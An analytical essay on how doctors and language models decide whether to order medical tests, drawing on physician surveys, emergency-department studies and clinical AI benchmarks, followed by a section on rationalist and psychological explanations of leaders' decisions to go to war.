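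The practitioners in the American survey had a median of three years in practice, but more experienced doctors also overestimate the probability of disease. *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results* (Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 414 family physicians in Istanbul who had been working for 17 years on average. The interviews adapted the American cases and added cervical cancer, colorectal cancer and Covid-19. The median estimate for cervical cancer in a woman without symptoms was 5% before a smear test and 50% after a positive one, against reference values of 0.01% and 0.14%. For pneumonia, the physicians said 20% before an X-ray and 85% after a positive one, against reference values of 5% and 6.2%. Their median answer to the question that supplied all the numbers was again 95%.

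The physicians' estimates were closest to the reference values for Covid-19, which Ataç and colleagues attribute to up-to-date guidance from the health ministry. The physicians put the chance of infection at 80% before a test (reference range 45% to 56%), 99% after a positive result (reference value 95%) and 50% after a negative one (reference value 0.04%). The 50% estimate is probably too high, but the 0.04% reference value looks much too low, since it implies a test that misses at most about one infection in 2,000.

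Doctors in both surveys worked from written or spoken descriptions, with no real patient to examine or to harm with a wrong answer. Researchers have since given the American cases to language models, which makes that survey a useful human baseline. But it measures doctors' estimates, and what they do in a hospital could be better or worse.

### Testing for heart attacks

In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019) studied doctors' real decisions in 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a top-ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. In 2.9% of visits, doctors tested for a blocked coronary artery, the usual cause of a heart attack. They used either a stress test or catheterisation, in which a cardiologist threads an instrument into the arteries. Of the tested patients, 14.6% later had a stent or bypass surgery, and Mullainathan and Obermeyer counted their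 tests as positive.

They trained an algorithm to predict which tests would be positive, using only what the hospital had on record when the patient arrived. It was a statistical model with 16,405 possible inputs, not a language model. They then ranked patients outside the training data by their predicted risk.

On average, testing cost $89,714 for each year of life gained, below the $150,000 limit commonly used in the United States to judge good value. But the cost varied widely with patients' predicted risk, from $46,017 per year of life among the fifth of tested patients with the highest risk to $1.35 million among the fifth with the lowest. For 62% of the tests, the cost per year of life gained was above the limit.

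It was harder to find out whether doctors had also failed to test patients who needed it, because nobody knows what those tests would have shown. The algorithm's predictions implied that testing the high-risk patients doctors hadn't tested would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found in the same data. Mullainathan and Obermeyer rejected this figure as implausible. Doctors can see how a patient looks and read an ECG, and the algorithm had neither kind of information. When the researchers added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for all of the highest-risk untested patients, so the doctors had often been right to disagree with the algorithm.

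The researchers checked what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days, counting deaths, dangerous heart rhythms and heart attacks that doctors diagnosed late. Guidelines recommend considering a test if the chance of such an event is above 2%. The rate among all untested patients was 1.1%, so most of them rightly went without a test. In the group with the highest predicted risk, 15.6% had such an event and 3.3% died. That group made up only 0.15% of untested patients, but groups making up 6.9% had rates high enough to justify considering a test.

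Doctors apparently did not suspect a heart problem in some high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer looked at those who had received neither a test nor an ECG, and 4.3% of them had a serious event within 30 days. If the doctors had recognised the danger but decided that these patients were too frail for treatment, they would at least have ordered an ECG, which is cheap and harmless.

Their most direct evidence comes from differences between shifts. Some triage teams sent more patients for testing than others, and which team a patient saw depended largely on when they arrived. Arriving on a high-testing shift made no measurable difference to survival for patients overall, but for those in the highest-risk fifth it cut the risk of dying within a year by about 2.5 percentage points, or roughly a third. The comparison is valid only if the triage team affected survival solely through testing,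 and it cannot show how testing would affect patients whom no team would have tested.

Together, these findings are strong evidence that the hospital's doctors tested too many low-risk patients and too few high-risk ones. The number of high-risk patients they missed is much less certain. Testing them would have increased the number of tests by 15.6% to 99.5%, depending on the assumptions. The same pattern appeared in 4.4 million visits by patients on Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, though those records were less detailed.

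To both order too many tests and miss high-risk patients, doctors must be ranking patients wrongly. If they only overestimated everybody's risk, they would order too many tests but would seldom miss a high-risk patient. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors rely on too few facts. The model that best predicted whom doctors would test used 49 variables, while predicting who had a blockage took 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to symptoms that fit the stereotype of a heart attack. At the same predicted risk, patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to get a test.

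Gigerenzer and Brighton's defence of simple rules does little to justify the doctors' use of them here, because the algorithm was trained on thousands of tests, which was enough data for the extra variables to improve its predictions.

Telling doctors to test less would not have solved the problem. The shifts that tested least tested only 0.4% of low-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the shifts that tested most, but they also tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. Experience seemed to help more, since doctors with more years of practice ordered fewer tests overall and matched them better to patients' risk, although this is only a correlation.

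### Defensive testing

So far we have counted only the patient's gains and losses, but the doctor has some too. The family of a patient who dies of a missed disease may sue, while patients seldom complain about an unnecessary scan. Defensive testing means ordering a test to protect the doctor when it is not worthwhile for the patient.

In the earlier example of the threshold formula, a sick patient gains 10 units from treatment. If a doctor who misses the disease also personally loses 20 units, catching it is worth 30 in the doctor's calculation, and the testing threshold falls from 3.3% to 1.1%. A patient with a 2% chance of disease will then get a test that does the patient 0.12 units of harm on average, even though the doctor has estimated the risk correctly. If the doctor also ignored the harm the test itself does to the patient, the threshold would drop further to 0.7%.

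Doctors have reason to worry about missed diagnoses. *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* reports that diagnostic errors account for 63% of malpractice claims against British general practitioners. Obermeyer's *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* lists missed heart attacks as the top malpractice claim, even though up to 90% of tests for them are wasted. These figures show that doctors have a motive to order extra tests, but not how many tests they order because of it. A doctor might order the same test out of fear of a lawsuit, because each test brings in a payment, or because they honestly overestimate the patient's risk.

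Fear of lawsuits also cannot explain the whole pattern in the heart attack data, because it gives doctors a reason to order too many tests but not to leave the patients at highest risk untested.

### How much harm diagnostic errors do

Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, estimated that 795,000 Americans a year (plausible range 598,000 to 1,023,000) die or become permanently disabled after a doctor misses a dangerous disease or diagnoses it late. An estimated 371,000 of them die.

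The researchers started with 15 diseases and multiplied the number of cases of each by the share that doctors miss and the share of missed cases that end in serious harm. About 952,000 Americans have a stroke each year. Doctors initially miss 17.5% of these, or about 166,000, and about 94,000 of those patients suffer serious harm. The miss rate is 20.4% for blood clots in the veins and lungs, but only 1.5% for heart attacks. The researchers then scaled up the results to cover all other dangerous diseases. Across the three main categories (vascular events, infections and cancers), doctors miss an average of about 11% of cases of dangerous diseases. Most visits to a doctor don't involve such a disease, so the chance of serious harm from a misdiagnosis is below 0.1% per visit.

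Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber (2023), in *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?*, point out a weakness in this calculation. For every disease, Newman-Toker and colleagues started from the same figure, that 30.8% of diagnostic errors lead to serious harm, and then adjusted it for the disease's severity. The figure comes from five studies covering 1,216 errors in total. Two of the studies asked doctors to recall an error, and people presumably remember the worst ones. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues would also say that errors contributed to the harm, not that they caused it, because it is hard to know whether a patient would have survived with the right diagnosis. They prefer Newman-Toker and colleagues' lower figure of 549,000, which counts only each patient's main diagnosis, but they agree that the problem is very large.

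A related estimate for emergency departments caused a more bitter dispute. In December 2022 a US government agency published a review, also led by Newman-Toker, which put the rate of misdiagnosis there at 5.7%. MDedge reported that the overall rates came from three studies, from Canada, Spain and Switzerland. The death rate of 0.2% had even weaker support, since it came from one death in one small study, according to ACEP Now's *Report on ED Diagnostic Errors Sparks Controversy* (2023). The statistical uncertainty ran from 0.005% to 1.1%, or 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year. The reviewers called that range "implausibly wide" and substituted a narrower one. Emergency doctors' organisations called the conclusions "misleading, incomplete, and erroneous" in a joint letter, AAEM's *AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*. Hardeep Singh, who has studied diagnostic errors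 since 2005, accused the reviewers of cherry-picking but agreed that such errors are a significant problem.

In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?*, Newman-Toker (2025) has since used newer figures for the number of visits to raise the national estimate to about 909,000 serious harms a year. Newman-Toker defends this estimate partly by arguing that misdiagnosis very probably accounts for 5% to 20% of all American deaths, or 164,000 to 656,000 a year. That range draws on the team's own 2023 paper, so it is not an independent check on the estimate.

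Better support comes from a study by Dalal and colleagues, which Newman-Toker describes. Reviewers read the records of 675 admissions to a Boston hospital and estimated that about 7.2% of all its general medical inpatients had suffered a harmful diagnostic error, and 1.1% a severely harmful one. But pairs of reviewers reading the same record agreed only moderately about whether there had been an error. Their agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, and it rose to 0.87 only after discussion and a panel. If trained reviewers disagree this much, studies that use different reviewers or definitions can easily arrive at different error rates.

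The disputed national totals also leave out the harm from unnecessary tests, false alarms and treatment for diseases that patients didn't have. They count the diseases that doctors missed, so a doctor who tested everybody would look safer than one who followed the thresholds, even if the extra tests did more harm than good.

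## How language models decide to order a test

A language model orders a test by writing the test's name, and a person or another program must then act on the order. The model generates text token by token without using a testing threshold, although it may write one out if the prompt asks for it. To learn whether models order tests sensibly, researchers have to give them cases and see what they order. These studies differ in whether they penalize unnecessary tests.

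### Estimating the chance of disease

The practitioners whom Morgan and colleagues surveyed overestimated the probability of disease in all four cases. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) gave each of the same cases 100 times to o1-preview, a model that OpenAI released in September 2024 and has since replaced. *Science* published their paper as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the figures below come from the 2024 preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. The average error is measured in percentage points from the middle of the reference range.

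| Case | Reference range | o1-preview, median | GPT-4, median | Average error, o1-preview | Average error, practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, before the test | 25–42% | 70% | 72% | 31.6 | 47.7 |
| after a positive result | 46–65% | 94.9% | 95% | 37.5 | 38.5 |
| after a negative result | 10–19% | 28.5% | 25% | 14.8 | 39.9 |
| Breast cancer, before the test | 0.2–0.3% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 0.2 | 8.5 |
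| after a positive result | 3–9% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| after a negative result | under 0.05% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 11.3 |
| Cardiac ischaemia, before the test | 1–4.4% | 5% | 2.5% | 2.4 | 11.9 |
| after a positive result | 2–11% | 10.9% | 68.7% | 5.7 | 56.3 |
| after a negative result | 0.4–2.5% | 2% | 5% | 1.0 | 8.6 |
| Urinary tract infection, before the test | 0–1% | 15% | 25.6% | 13.8 | 32.4 |
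| after a positive result | 0–8.3% | 90% | 90% | 78.2 | 62.2 |
| after a negative result | 0–0.1% | 1% | 5% | 1.8 | 11.8 |

o1-preview was closer to the reference than the practitioners on 11 of the 12 questions. It did especially well on the stress test for cardiac ischaemia. The reference ranges imply that a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 2 to 2.7, so a starting estimate of 5% should become roughly 10% to 12%, and o1-preview gave 10.9%. GPT-4 jumped from 2.5% to 68.7%, almost exactly where the practitioners had ended up.

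The exception was the man with foul-smelling urine, whose chance of infection o1-preview put at 90% after a positive culture. A doctor who relied on that figure would prescribe antibiotics that the patient very probably didn't need. o1-preview's estimates for pneumonia were also much too high.

The model's answers also varied less than the practitioners' did, but running one model 100 times captures only occasion noise.

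### Naming the right test

Brodeur and colleagues studied the choice of tests more directly, using accounts of difficult diagnoses published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. o1-preview read each case, listed possible diagnoses and chose which tests to order next. Two physicians compared its choice with what the patient's own doctors had done. They judged it correct in 87.5% of 136 cases, helpful in another 11% and unhelpful in 1.5% (two cases).

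These figures have no human baseline, because nobody asked other doctors to choose tests for the same patients. They also don't measure whether the model orders too many tests. One of the preprint's examples is a patient with Crohn's disease, whose doctors began with a CT scan of the bowel. o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy "if indicated", and the physicians who scored the plan rated it as helpful. In another example, o1-preview proposed 20 investigations but omitted the crucial one, a blood ammonia test.

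In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter *Science* posted online, allenlimd argues that this kind of scoring rewards listing things. The complaint applies most strongly to the study's best-known result. On five cases about managing patients, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians who could use conventional resources but not a language model. One question in the scoring guide offered 19 points across 22 items and deducted nothing for needless or wrong tests. The physicians' answers also came from an earlier study, as they did in most of the experiments, so the physicians and the model had different graders.

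The critic is right about test choice. In the earlier threshold example, a test did 0.1 units of harm and treating a sick patient did 10 units of good. Thirty such tests would do 3 units of harm before anyone acted on the results. If each test also wrongly flagged 5% of healthy people, independently of the others, a healthy patient who had all thirty would have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm. A doctor could pick three tests from the list, but then the doctor would be deciding what to order.

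*Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and colleagues, 2024) used notes from 10,000 emergency visits and asked models for a decision instead of a list. The models had to decide whether to admit the patient, request imaging or prescribe antibiotics, and a needless request counted as an error. GPT-4-turbo was on average 8% less accurate than a resident physician, and GPT-3.5-turbo 24% less accurate. Both models are now very old, so the result is mainly useful as a reminder that the format of the question can change whether models or physicians are more accurate.

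### Second opinions in an emergency department

The best evidence in Brodeur and colleagues' study comes from a random sample of real patients who came to a Boston hospital's emergency department and were ill enough to be admitted. At three points in each visit, the full version of o1 and two experienced internal medicine physicians received the same written record and listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without being told who had written them, and could rarely guess.

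| Share of 76 patients with an exact or very close diagnosis on the list | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The preprint gave slightly different figures for triage, 65.8% for o1 against 54.4% and 48.1% for the physicians, based on 79 patients. In the published version, o1 led the better physician by nine patients at triage, when the least information was available, and by two on admission.

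The cap of five diagnoses largely answers the objection about long lists, but other objections remain. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey points out that the doctors and the model gave second opinions, and did not make decisions in real time or manage anyone's care. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield notes that nobody analysed which patients the model misdiagnosed, so its errors might be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms. The comparison also used only text, so neither o1 nor the two physicians could see, as an emergency doctor can, that a patient was grey and sweating.

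The experiment also couldn't measure how often o1 would raise a false alarm about somebody who should go home, because every patient in the sample was admitted. In a separate set of 18 teaching cases, o1-preview was not significantly better than physicians at listing the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Missing them carries the largest expected loss, so this result matters more than its small place in the paper suggests, though 18 cases could easily be too few to detect a real difference in either direction.

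### When every test has a price

A model has no reason to be selective when tests are free. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a 2025 Microsoft paper by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, addressed this with the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, which turns 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into interactive exercises. The doctor or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders specific tests and commits to one diagnosis.

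A second language model has the full case and releases only what the participant asks for. It makes up a plausible result for any test that the published case doesn't mention, because in early trials the reply "not available" had given participants a clue that they were on the wrong track. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come mostly from a large American health system's price list. A third model compares the final diagnosis with the published one.

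| Participant | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 doctors | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, on a budget | 79.9% | about $2,400 |
| o3 with the orchestrator, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several orchestrated runs combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The orchestrator is a program that prompts one model to play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of diagnoses with probabilities, and the second picks the tests that best distinguish between them. The third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to poor-value tests, and the fifth checks the output for mistakes.

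In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. Plain o3 investigated antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. The orchestrated version asked about hand sanitiser before ordering anything and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

The number of tests a language model orders depends partly on how it is set up. Plain o3 seemed to order too many, spending more than two and a half times as much as the doctors. With different instructions and a budget, the same model spent less than a third as much as plain o3 and was no less accurate.

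The doctors' 19.9% is a poor guide to how they perform at work. Seventeen were primary care physicians and four were hospital generalists, and they faced cases that the journal had chosen for their difficulty. The researchers barred them from search engines, language models and all other online medical sources, because the published answers were online. At work they would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. Even the best of them scored only 41%. The doctors saw only the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the models' results on all 304. The models did slightly better on those 56, so using all 304 did not inflate their results.

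A bigger problem for the cost comparison is that every patient had a serious and often rare disease, so persistent testing was usually worthwhile. In an ordinary clinic, where many patients are healthy or have minor complaints, the same habit would produce many false alarms, which Nori and colleagues acknowledge they could not measure.

The benchmark also gives participants unlimited time. In *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making* (Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro managed simulated patients who could deteriorate while it waited for test results. It ordered the most informative tests first, and its stated confidence was well calibrated. It matched or beat medical students at completing the cases, though it talked to the patients less. The students had played the same scenarios more than 14,000 times. But there were only four scenarios,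 and the researchers checked calibration on just the three set in an emergency room, so the result is weak evidence of calibration in general.

### Chest pain, one result at a time

Chest pain is closer to an ordinary problem of judgement, because it can come from a heart attack or a strained muscle. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Before the Answer*, built the EDBench-CP benchmark from the records of 9,302 emergency visits for chest pain at a Boston hospital. They did not select the visits by diagnosis, although all the patients were eventually admitted.

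Each exercise starts with the triage record and the patient's account of the pain. The original account often revealed the diagnosis because doctors had written it afterwards, so the researchers used a language model to remove anything nobody could have known on arrival. The model under test then writes a short interpretation and requests one item at a time. The medical history, physical examination and vital signs are free. An ECG costs $15, a blood draw $45 and a CT scan of the chest arteries $281. The program returns the patient's actual result, or reports that none exists, and charges for the request either way. After at most 20 steps, the model must give its diagnosis in its own words.

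In one case, a 55-year-old man had three weeks of chest pain when walking. The model Qwen3.8-27B began with an ECG, which showed no sign of an acute heart attack. It then ordered a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. The troponin test was negative, but the same blood sample contained a high level of D-dimer, which can indicate a clot. The model then ordered a CT scan, which showed clots in the arteries of both lungs, and gave the correct diagnosis after spending $341.

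Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, scored the diagnoses from 1 to 5, using a marking guide that the researchers had adjusted to match a physician's scores. The researchers counted an answer as a dangerous miss if it scored 1 or 2 and the patient had a heart attack, a clot in the lungs or another condition that can kill within hours. This measure seems fairly robust, since on one set of 400 answers the dangerous-miss rate was 29.5% using the physician's scores and 27.3% using the model's scores with the adjusted guide.

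Wu, Yang and colleagues ran ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) on 400 of the visits, 139 of which involved a time-critical diagnosis. With text alone, the models missed between 24.5% and 45.3% of these diagnoses. Qwen3.8-27B had the best average score and the lowest median cost, $105, but it was right only about half the time and missed 30.2% of the time-critical diagnoses. The model that missed the fewest had a slightly lower average score, so the most accurate model was not the safest.

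Three of the ten models had extra medical training, which didn't help overall. One of them, Hulu-Med-30A3, spent 83.7% of its money on tests with no recorded result, often by ordering the same one repeatedly.

The researchers also gave each model the complete record at once, to separate choosing tests from interpreting them. Every model did better this way than when it chose its own tests. With tests they chose themselves, most models achieved between two fifths and four fifths of the improvement that the full record gave over the first description of the patient alone. Poor test choice was a substantial part of the problem, but in 45% of the cases where a model failed after choosing its own tests, it also failed with the full record.

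Four emergency physicians from a hospital in Hangzhou, China, worked through the same cases using a web tool. The researchers removed submissions that took under 30 seconds or involved fewer than two actions, which left 307 cases, 125 of them time-critical.

| On the same 307 cases | Correct | Dangerous misses | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four physicians | 36.8% | 33.6% | $613 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with ECG images | 57.0% | 24.8% | $105 |

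The difference in dangerous misses is 11 patients. Five of the nine models that could read ECG images had a lower miss rate than the physicians, and four had a higher one. Individual physicians' miss rates ranged from 25.6% to 50.0%. One physician missed 26.1% of the time-critical diagnoses in their assigned cases, while Qwen3.8-27B missed 43.5% in the same cases.

The results do not justify concluding that the better models are safer than emergency physicians. The physicians read machine translations of American records in an unfamiliar tool and wrote their answers in Chinese, which the researchers then had translated back. Each physician worked on different patients. The physicians also ordered about three scans per patient, compared with one for Qwen3.8-27B, but early scanning is cheap and normal in their hospitals and expensive at the American prices used here. The ten models were all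 small enough to run on a local server, and none was a leading closed model. The comparison probably understates what both doctors and the best models can do, but it does not show which it understates more.

The benchmark is itself biased, because it can only return results for tests the patient's doctors ordered. A model that sensibly orders another troponin test gets no result if the hospital never ran one, but is still charged for it.

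### When one result decides the diagnosis

In EDBench-CP, the models' clinical mistakes commonly came from treating a single test result as conclusive. Troponin can take hours to rise after a heart attack starts, so doctors repeat the test and look for a change. When models missed a heart attack, they had typically looked at only one of three available troponin results. Models also took a negative result to rule out a heart problem. They then overlooked unstable angina, in which the heart is short of blood but not yet damaged, or stopped before ordering the scan that would have shown a clot or a torn aorta.

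Qwen3.8-27B made the opposite mistake with a patient who had kidney failure and had missed dialysis. The patient's troponin was 39 times the upper limit of normal. The model attributed this to the kidney disease, which can keep troponin high for years. It noted that a further rise would settle the question, but never ordered the $45 repeat test. It then cited a normal result for another heart enzyme, though nobody had measured that enzyme, and diagnosed chest pain unrelated to the heart. The patient had had a heart attack, which the same model diagnosed correctly when it was given the full record.

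The instructions given to every model may have contributed to this error. They included a preference for cheap tests, a warning about raised troponin in kidney failure and the line "don't over-call an MI on a mildly abnormal value" (an MI is a heart attack). A reading of 39 times the limit is not mild, but a warning against one mistake can easily encourage the opposite mistake. The doctors in Mullainathan and Obermeyer's data also relied on too few facts. It seems stranger that the model named the test it needed and then didn't order it.

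### Severe harm and what models leave out

A missed diagnosis is only one way to harm a patient. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) examined whole plans of care, including tests, drugs, referrals and follow-up. They began with 100 questions based on ones that Stanford doctors had sent to specialists. For each question they listed actions a doctor might take, 4,249 in all, and three physicians rated how much good or harm each action would do. An error counted as severe only if all three agreed.

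An updated version of the study covers models up to GPT-5.5, tested in the first half of 2026. A doctor who followed the advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model. Specialised tools that search the medical literature before answering had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an essential test.

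One case concerned a woman with advanced skin cancer who had a dangerous reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 recommended cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergist, and the grader found no errors in its answer. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro described going ahead cautiously as reasonable.

Doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any model's advice, but few doctors would do nothing. A better comparison is with the 101 generalist physicians who answered the same questions. Even those with access to GPT-5.4 scored below the leading models on their own. In the combined score used for this comparison, a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one, and a moderate error 8 times as much. The researchers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, so the score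 is not an estimate of expected loss. Nobody has measured whether a severe error does 24 times the harm of a mild one.

The researchers also made 1,000 variants of the cases by changing details that should not affect the advice, such as an irrelevant item in the patient's history. Every model did worse on the variants. Asking the same question twice would not reveal this kind of noise.

The rates of harm are probably higher than they would be among real patients. The automatic grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer had only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might not expect a model to mention. But the figures come from written questions about outpatients, so they don't show how often models would miss something in an emergency.

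Omissions can also depend heavily on the subject. *IatroBench* (2026), another benchmark, scores the harm from missing advice on a scale from 0 to 4. In one scenario about harm reduction (advice that makes a risky activity less dangerous), GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2 over five answers, while four of the other five models scored 0.2 or less. GPT-5.2 scored 0 or 1 in most of the emergency scenarios, so an average over all subjects would not show this difference between them.

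The easiest way to reduce omissions is to have the model recommend more actions, which brings back the problem of the thirty tests. In NOHARM, prompts that asked for completeness improved the general-purpose models' scores. The scoring deducts points for inappropriate recommendations, and the ranking hardly changed when Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues penalised long answers. But they left out the financial cost of tests, and the physicians rated many wasteful actions as "uncertain", which has little effect on the score. A model could therefore do well on this benchmark and still order more tests than a careful doctor would.

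## How leaders decide to go to war

A government that mobilises its army may change whether its rival attacks. The threshold method for medical tests doesn't allow for this kind of effect. It treats the probability of disease as fixed, because ordering a scan doesn't change whether the patient has a blood clot. Suppose a government puts the chance of an attack at 10%, and an attack would do 100 units of harm. Mobilising would halve the harm but also frighten the rival, raising the chance of attack to 30%. The expected loss would rise from 10 units to 15, while a planner who overlooked the rival's reaction would expect it to fall to 5.

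Unlike a doctor diagnosing a blood clot, a leader deciding whether to go to war also has to consider that the rival may be bluffing. The two governments want opposite outcomes, and citizens of the same country may disagree about how many lives a province is worth. Leaders have few comparable wars to learn from, and nobody sees what would have happened without the war.

Jervis (1988) notes in *War and Misperception* that a state's intentions may remain unclear to historians even after all its records are open. A correct prediction alone is little proof of good judgement. Soon after Hitler took power, the British diplomat Robert Vansittart predicted that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the status quo. He was right, but Jervis doubts that he had better reasoning or more evidence than the officials who disagreed.

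### Why rational leaders might fight

War costs both sides something, so they should be able to find a deal that leaves both better off than fighting would. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two states dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each side $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than $30.

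More generally, let the whole stake be worth 1. State A would win a war with probability *p*, and war would cost the two states *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. If *x* is A's share, both states prefer peace whenever

$$p-c_A<x<p+c_B$$

The range of acceptable deals is as wide as the two states' costs of war added together, so some deal is always better for both than fighting. This assumes that the states can divide the stake finely and that neither enjoys gambling. On Fearon's view, explaining a war requires showing why the two sides missed a better deal, not just that a leader expected to gain from fighting.

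One of Fearon's explanations for war is that leaders know things their opponents don't and have reasons to lie about them. Suppose two sides are disputing $100, and each is so certain of winning that it values war at $80. No division of the money will satisfy both. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would agree on the odds, so they must disagree because one side knows something the other doesn't. They could share what they know, but each would gain by exaggerating its strength. In July 1914, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia. The German secretary of state, Jagow, had already written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warnings had little effect.

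A rational leader may also choose to risk war. Suppose A and B are in a dispute over $100, and each has an even chance of winning a war. A knows that war would cost it $20 but doesn't know whether it would cost B $10 or $40. B would accept $40 if its costs are low and $10 if they are high. A can safely demand $60, or it can demand $90 and face war if B's costs are low. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B's costs are high, the larger demand is worth 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 30 = $72 on average, so A should make it despite the 30% risk of war.

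Fearon's other main explanation for war is that states cannot bind themselves to keep a promise. Suppose A and B are disputing $100 this year and another $100 next year, and a war now would settle both and cost each side $20. B has an 80% chance of winning now, but A is growing stronger, and B's chance will be 10% next year. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 200 − 20 = $140 to B and $20 to A. Both would prefer a deal that gave B $100 this year and $50 next year. But by next year B will be too weak to fight for its $50, and A will keep it. B can foresee this, so it attacks now. German leaders in 1914 had this worry about Russia's growing power, though Fearon doubts that it could have caused the war by itself.

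An advantage in striking first causes a similar problem. If the state that attacked first had an 80% chance of winning, attacking first would be worth $60 to each state in the original example. Each would need at least $60 to stay peaceful, but they have only $100 to share.

Fearon also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as a throne, but finds this explanation for war less convincing because states can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006) argues that such disputes are another case of promises that nobody can enforce. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. This would make it harder to score leaders on their decisions.

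Fearon treats each state as a single decision-maker. He leaves aside the possibility that leaders enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he considers it very important in practice. Such a leader can act in their own interest, like a doctor who orders a test to avoid a lawsuit.

### Misperception and overconfidence

Leaders can underestimate or overestimate a rival's hostility, and Jervis thinks overestimates are more common. People who know that their own intentions are peaceful assume that everyone else knows it too. As American troops advanced towards the Chinese border during the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger of Chinese intervention, because he assumed China understood that the United States was not a threat. When China did intervene, American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility.

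The way leaders think about losses can make this worse. Most people prefer a certain $10 to a 20% chance of $55, but they would rather take a 20% chance of losing $55 than lose $10 for certain. In both cases they choose the option with the slightly worse average result. Jervis infers that a leader may run a serious risk of a much larger war to reverse a recent setback.

In RSIS's *The War Puzzle Revisited* (2023), the political scientist Dominic Johnson argues that people overrate their own abilities and exaggerate the threats around them. He rejects the idea that leaders assess their strength rationally. A government with both biases sees more enemies than it has and expects to beat them. Johnson sees this in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, in which Russia exaggerated the danger to its security, then misjudged Ukraine's resistance and its own logistics.

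Examples of overconfident leaders who started wars are weak evidence by themselves, because equally overconfident leaders may have stayed at peace. Johnson's *Overconfidence and War* therefore examines two crises that ended without war (Munich in 1938 and Cuba in 1962) as well as two wars (World War I and Vietnam), but four cases cannot establish much. *Fortune Favours the Bold* (Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman, 2011) cites broader figures showing that states lost between a quarter and a half of the wars they started from 1500 onwards, and a majority of those they started since 1945. This record fits overconfidence, but it would also fit leaders who knew the odds were poor and thought that staying at peace would be worse.

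Overconfidence may persist despite the harm it does because it helps some states expand. Johnson, Weidmann and Cederman simulated 50 states on a grid of 900 provinces. Each state multiplied its own strength by a fixed confidence factor before deciding whether to attack a neighbour, but true strength determined who won. The overconfident states usually took over. Many overreached and disappeared, but others won several wars in a row, and each victory made the next one easier. Unbiased states passed up more chances to expand.

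Success here means the success of a state's strategy, and the simulation did not count the dead. A state that lost a war gave up only one province at a time, plus any that became cut off. A nuclear war could destroy both sides at once, so a habit that once helped states expand could now be disastrous.

### Which wars were mistakes?

The three accounts often describe the same war differently. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty. Fearon attributes much of this gap to Japan's secrets. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but could not prove this to Russia without revealing its plans. Jervis sees no misperception on the part of Japan, which knowingly gambled because it expected its position to get worse. Johnson counts Russia's estimate as overconfidence.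 All three could be right, because Russia may have misjudged its chances even if Japan did not.

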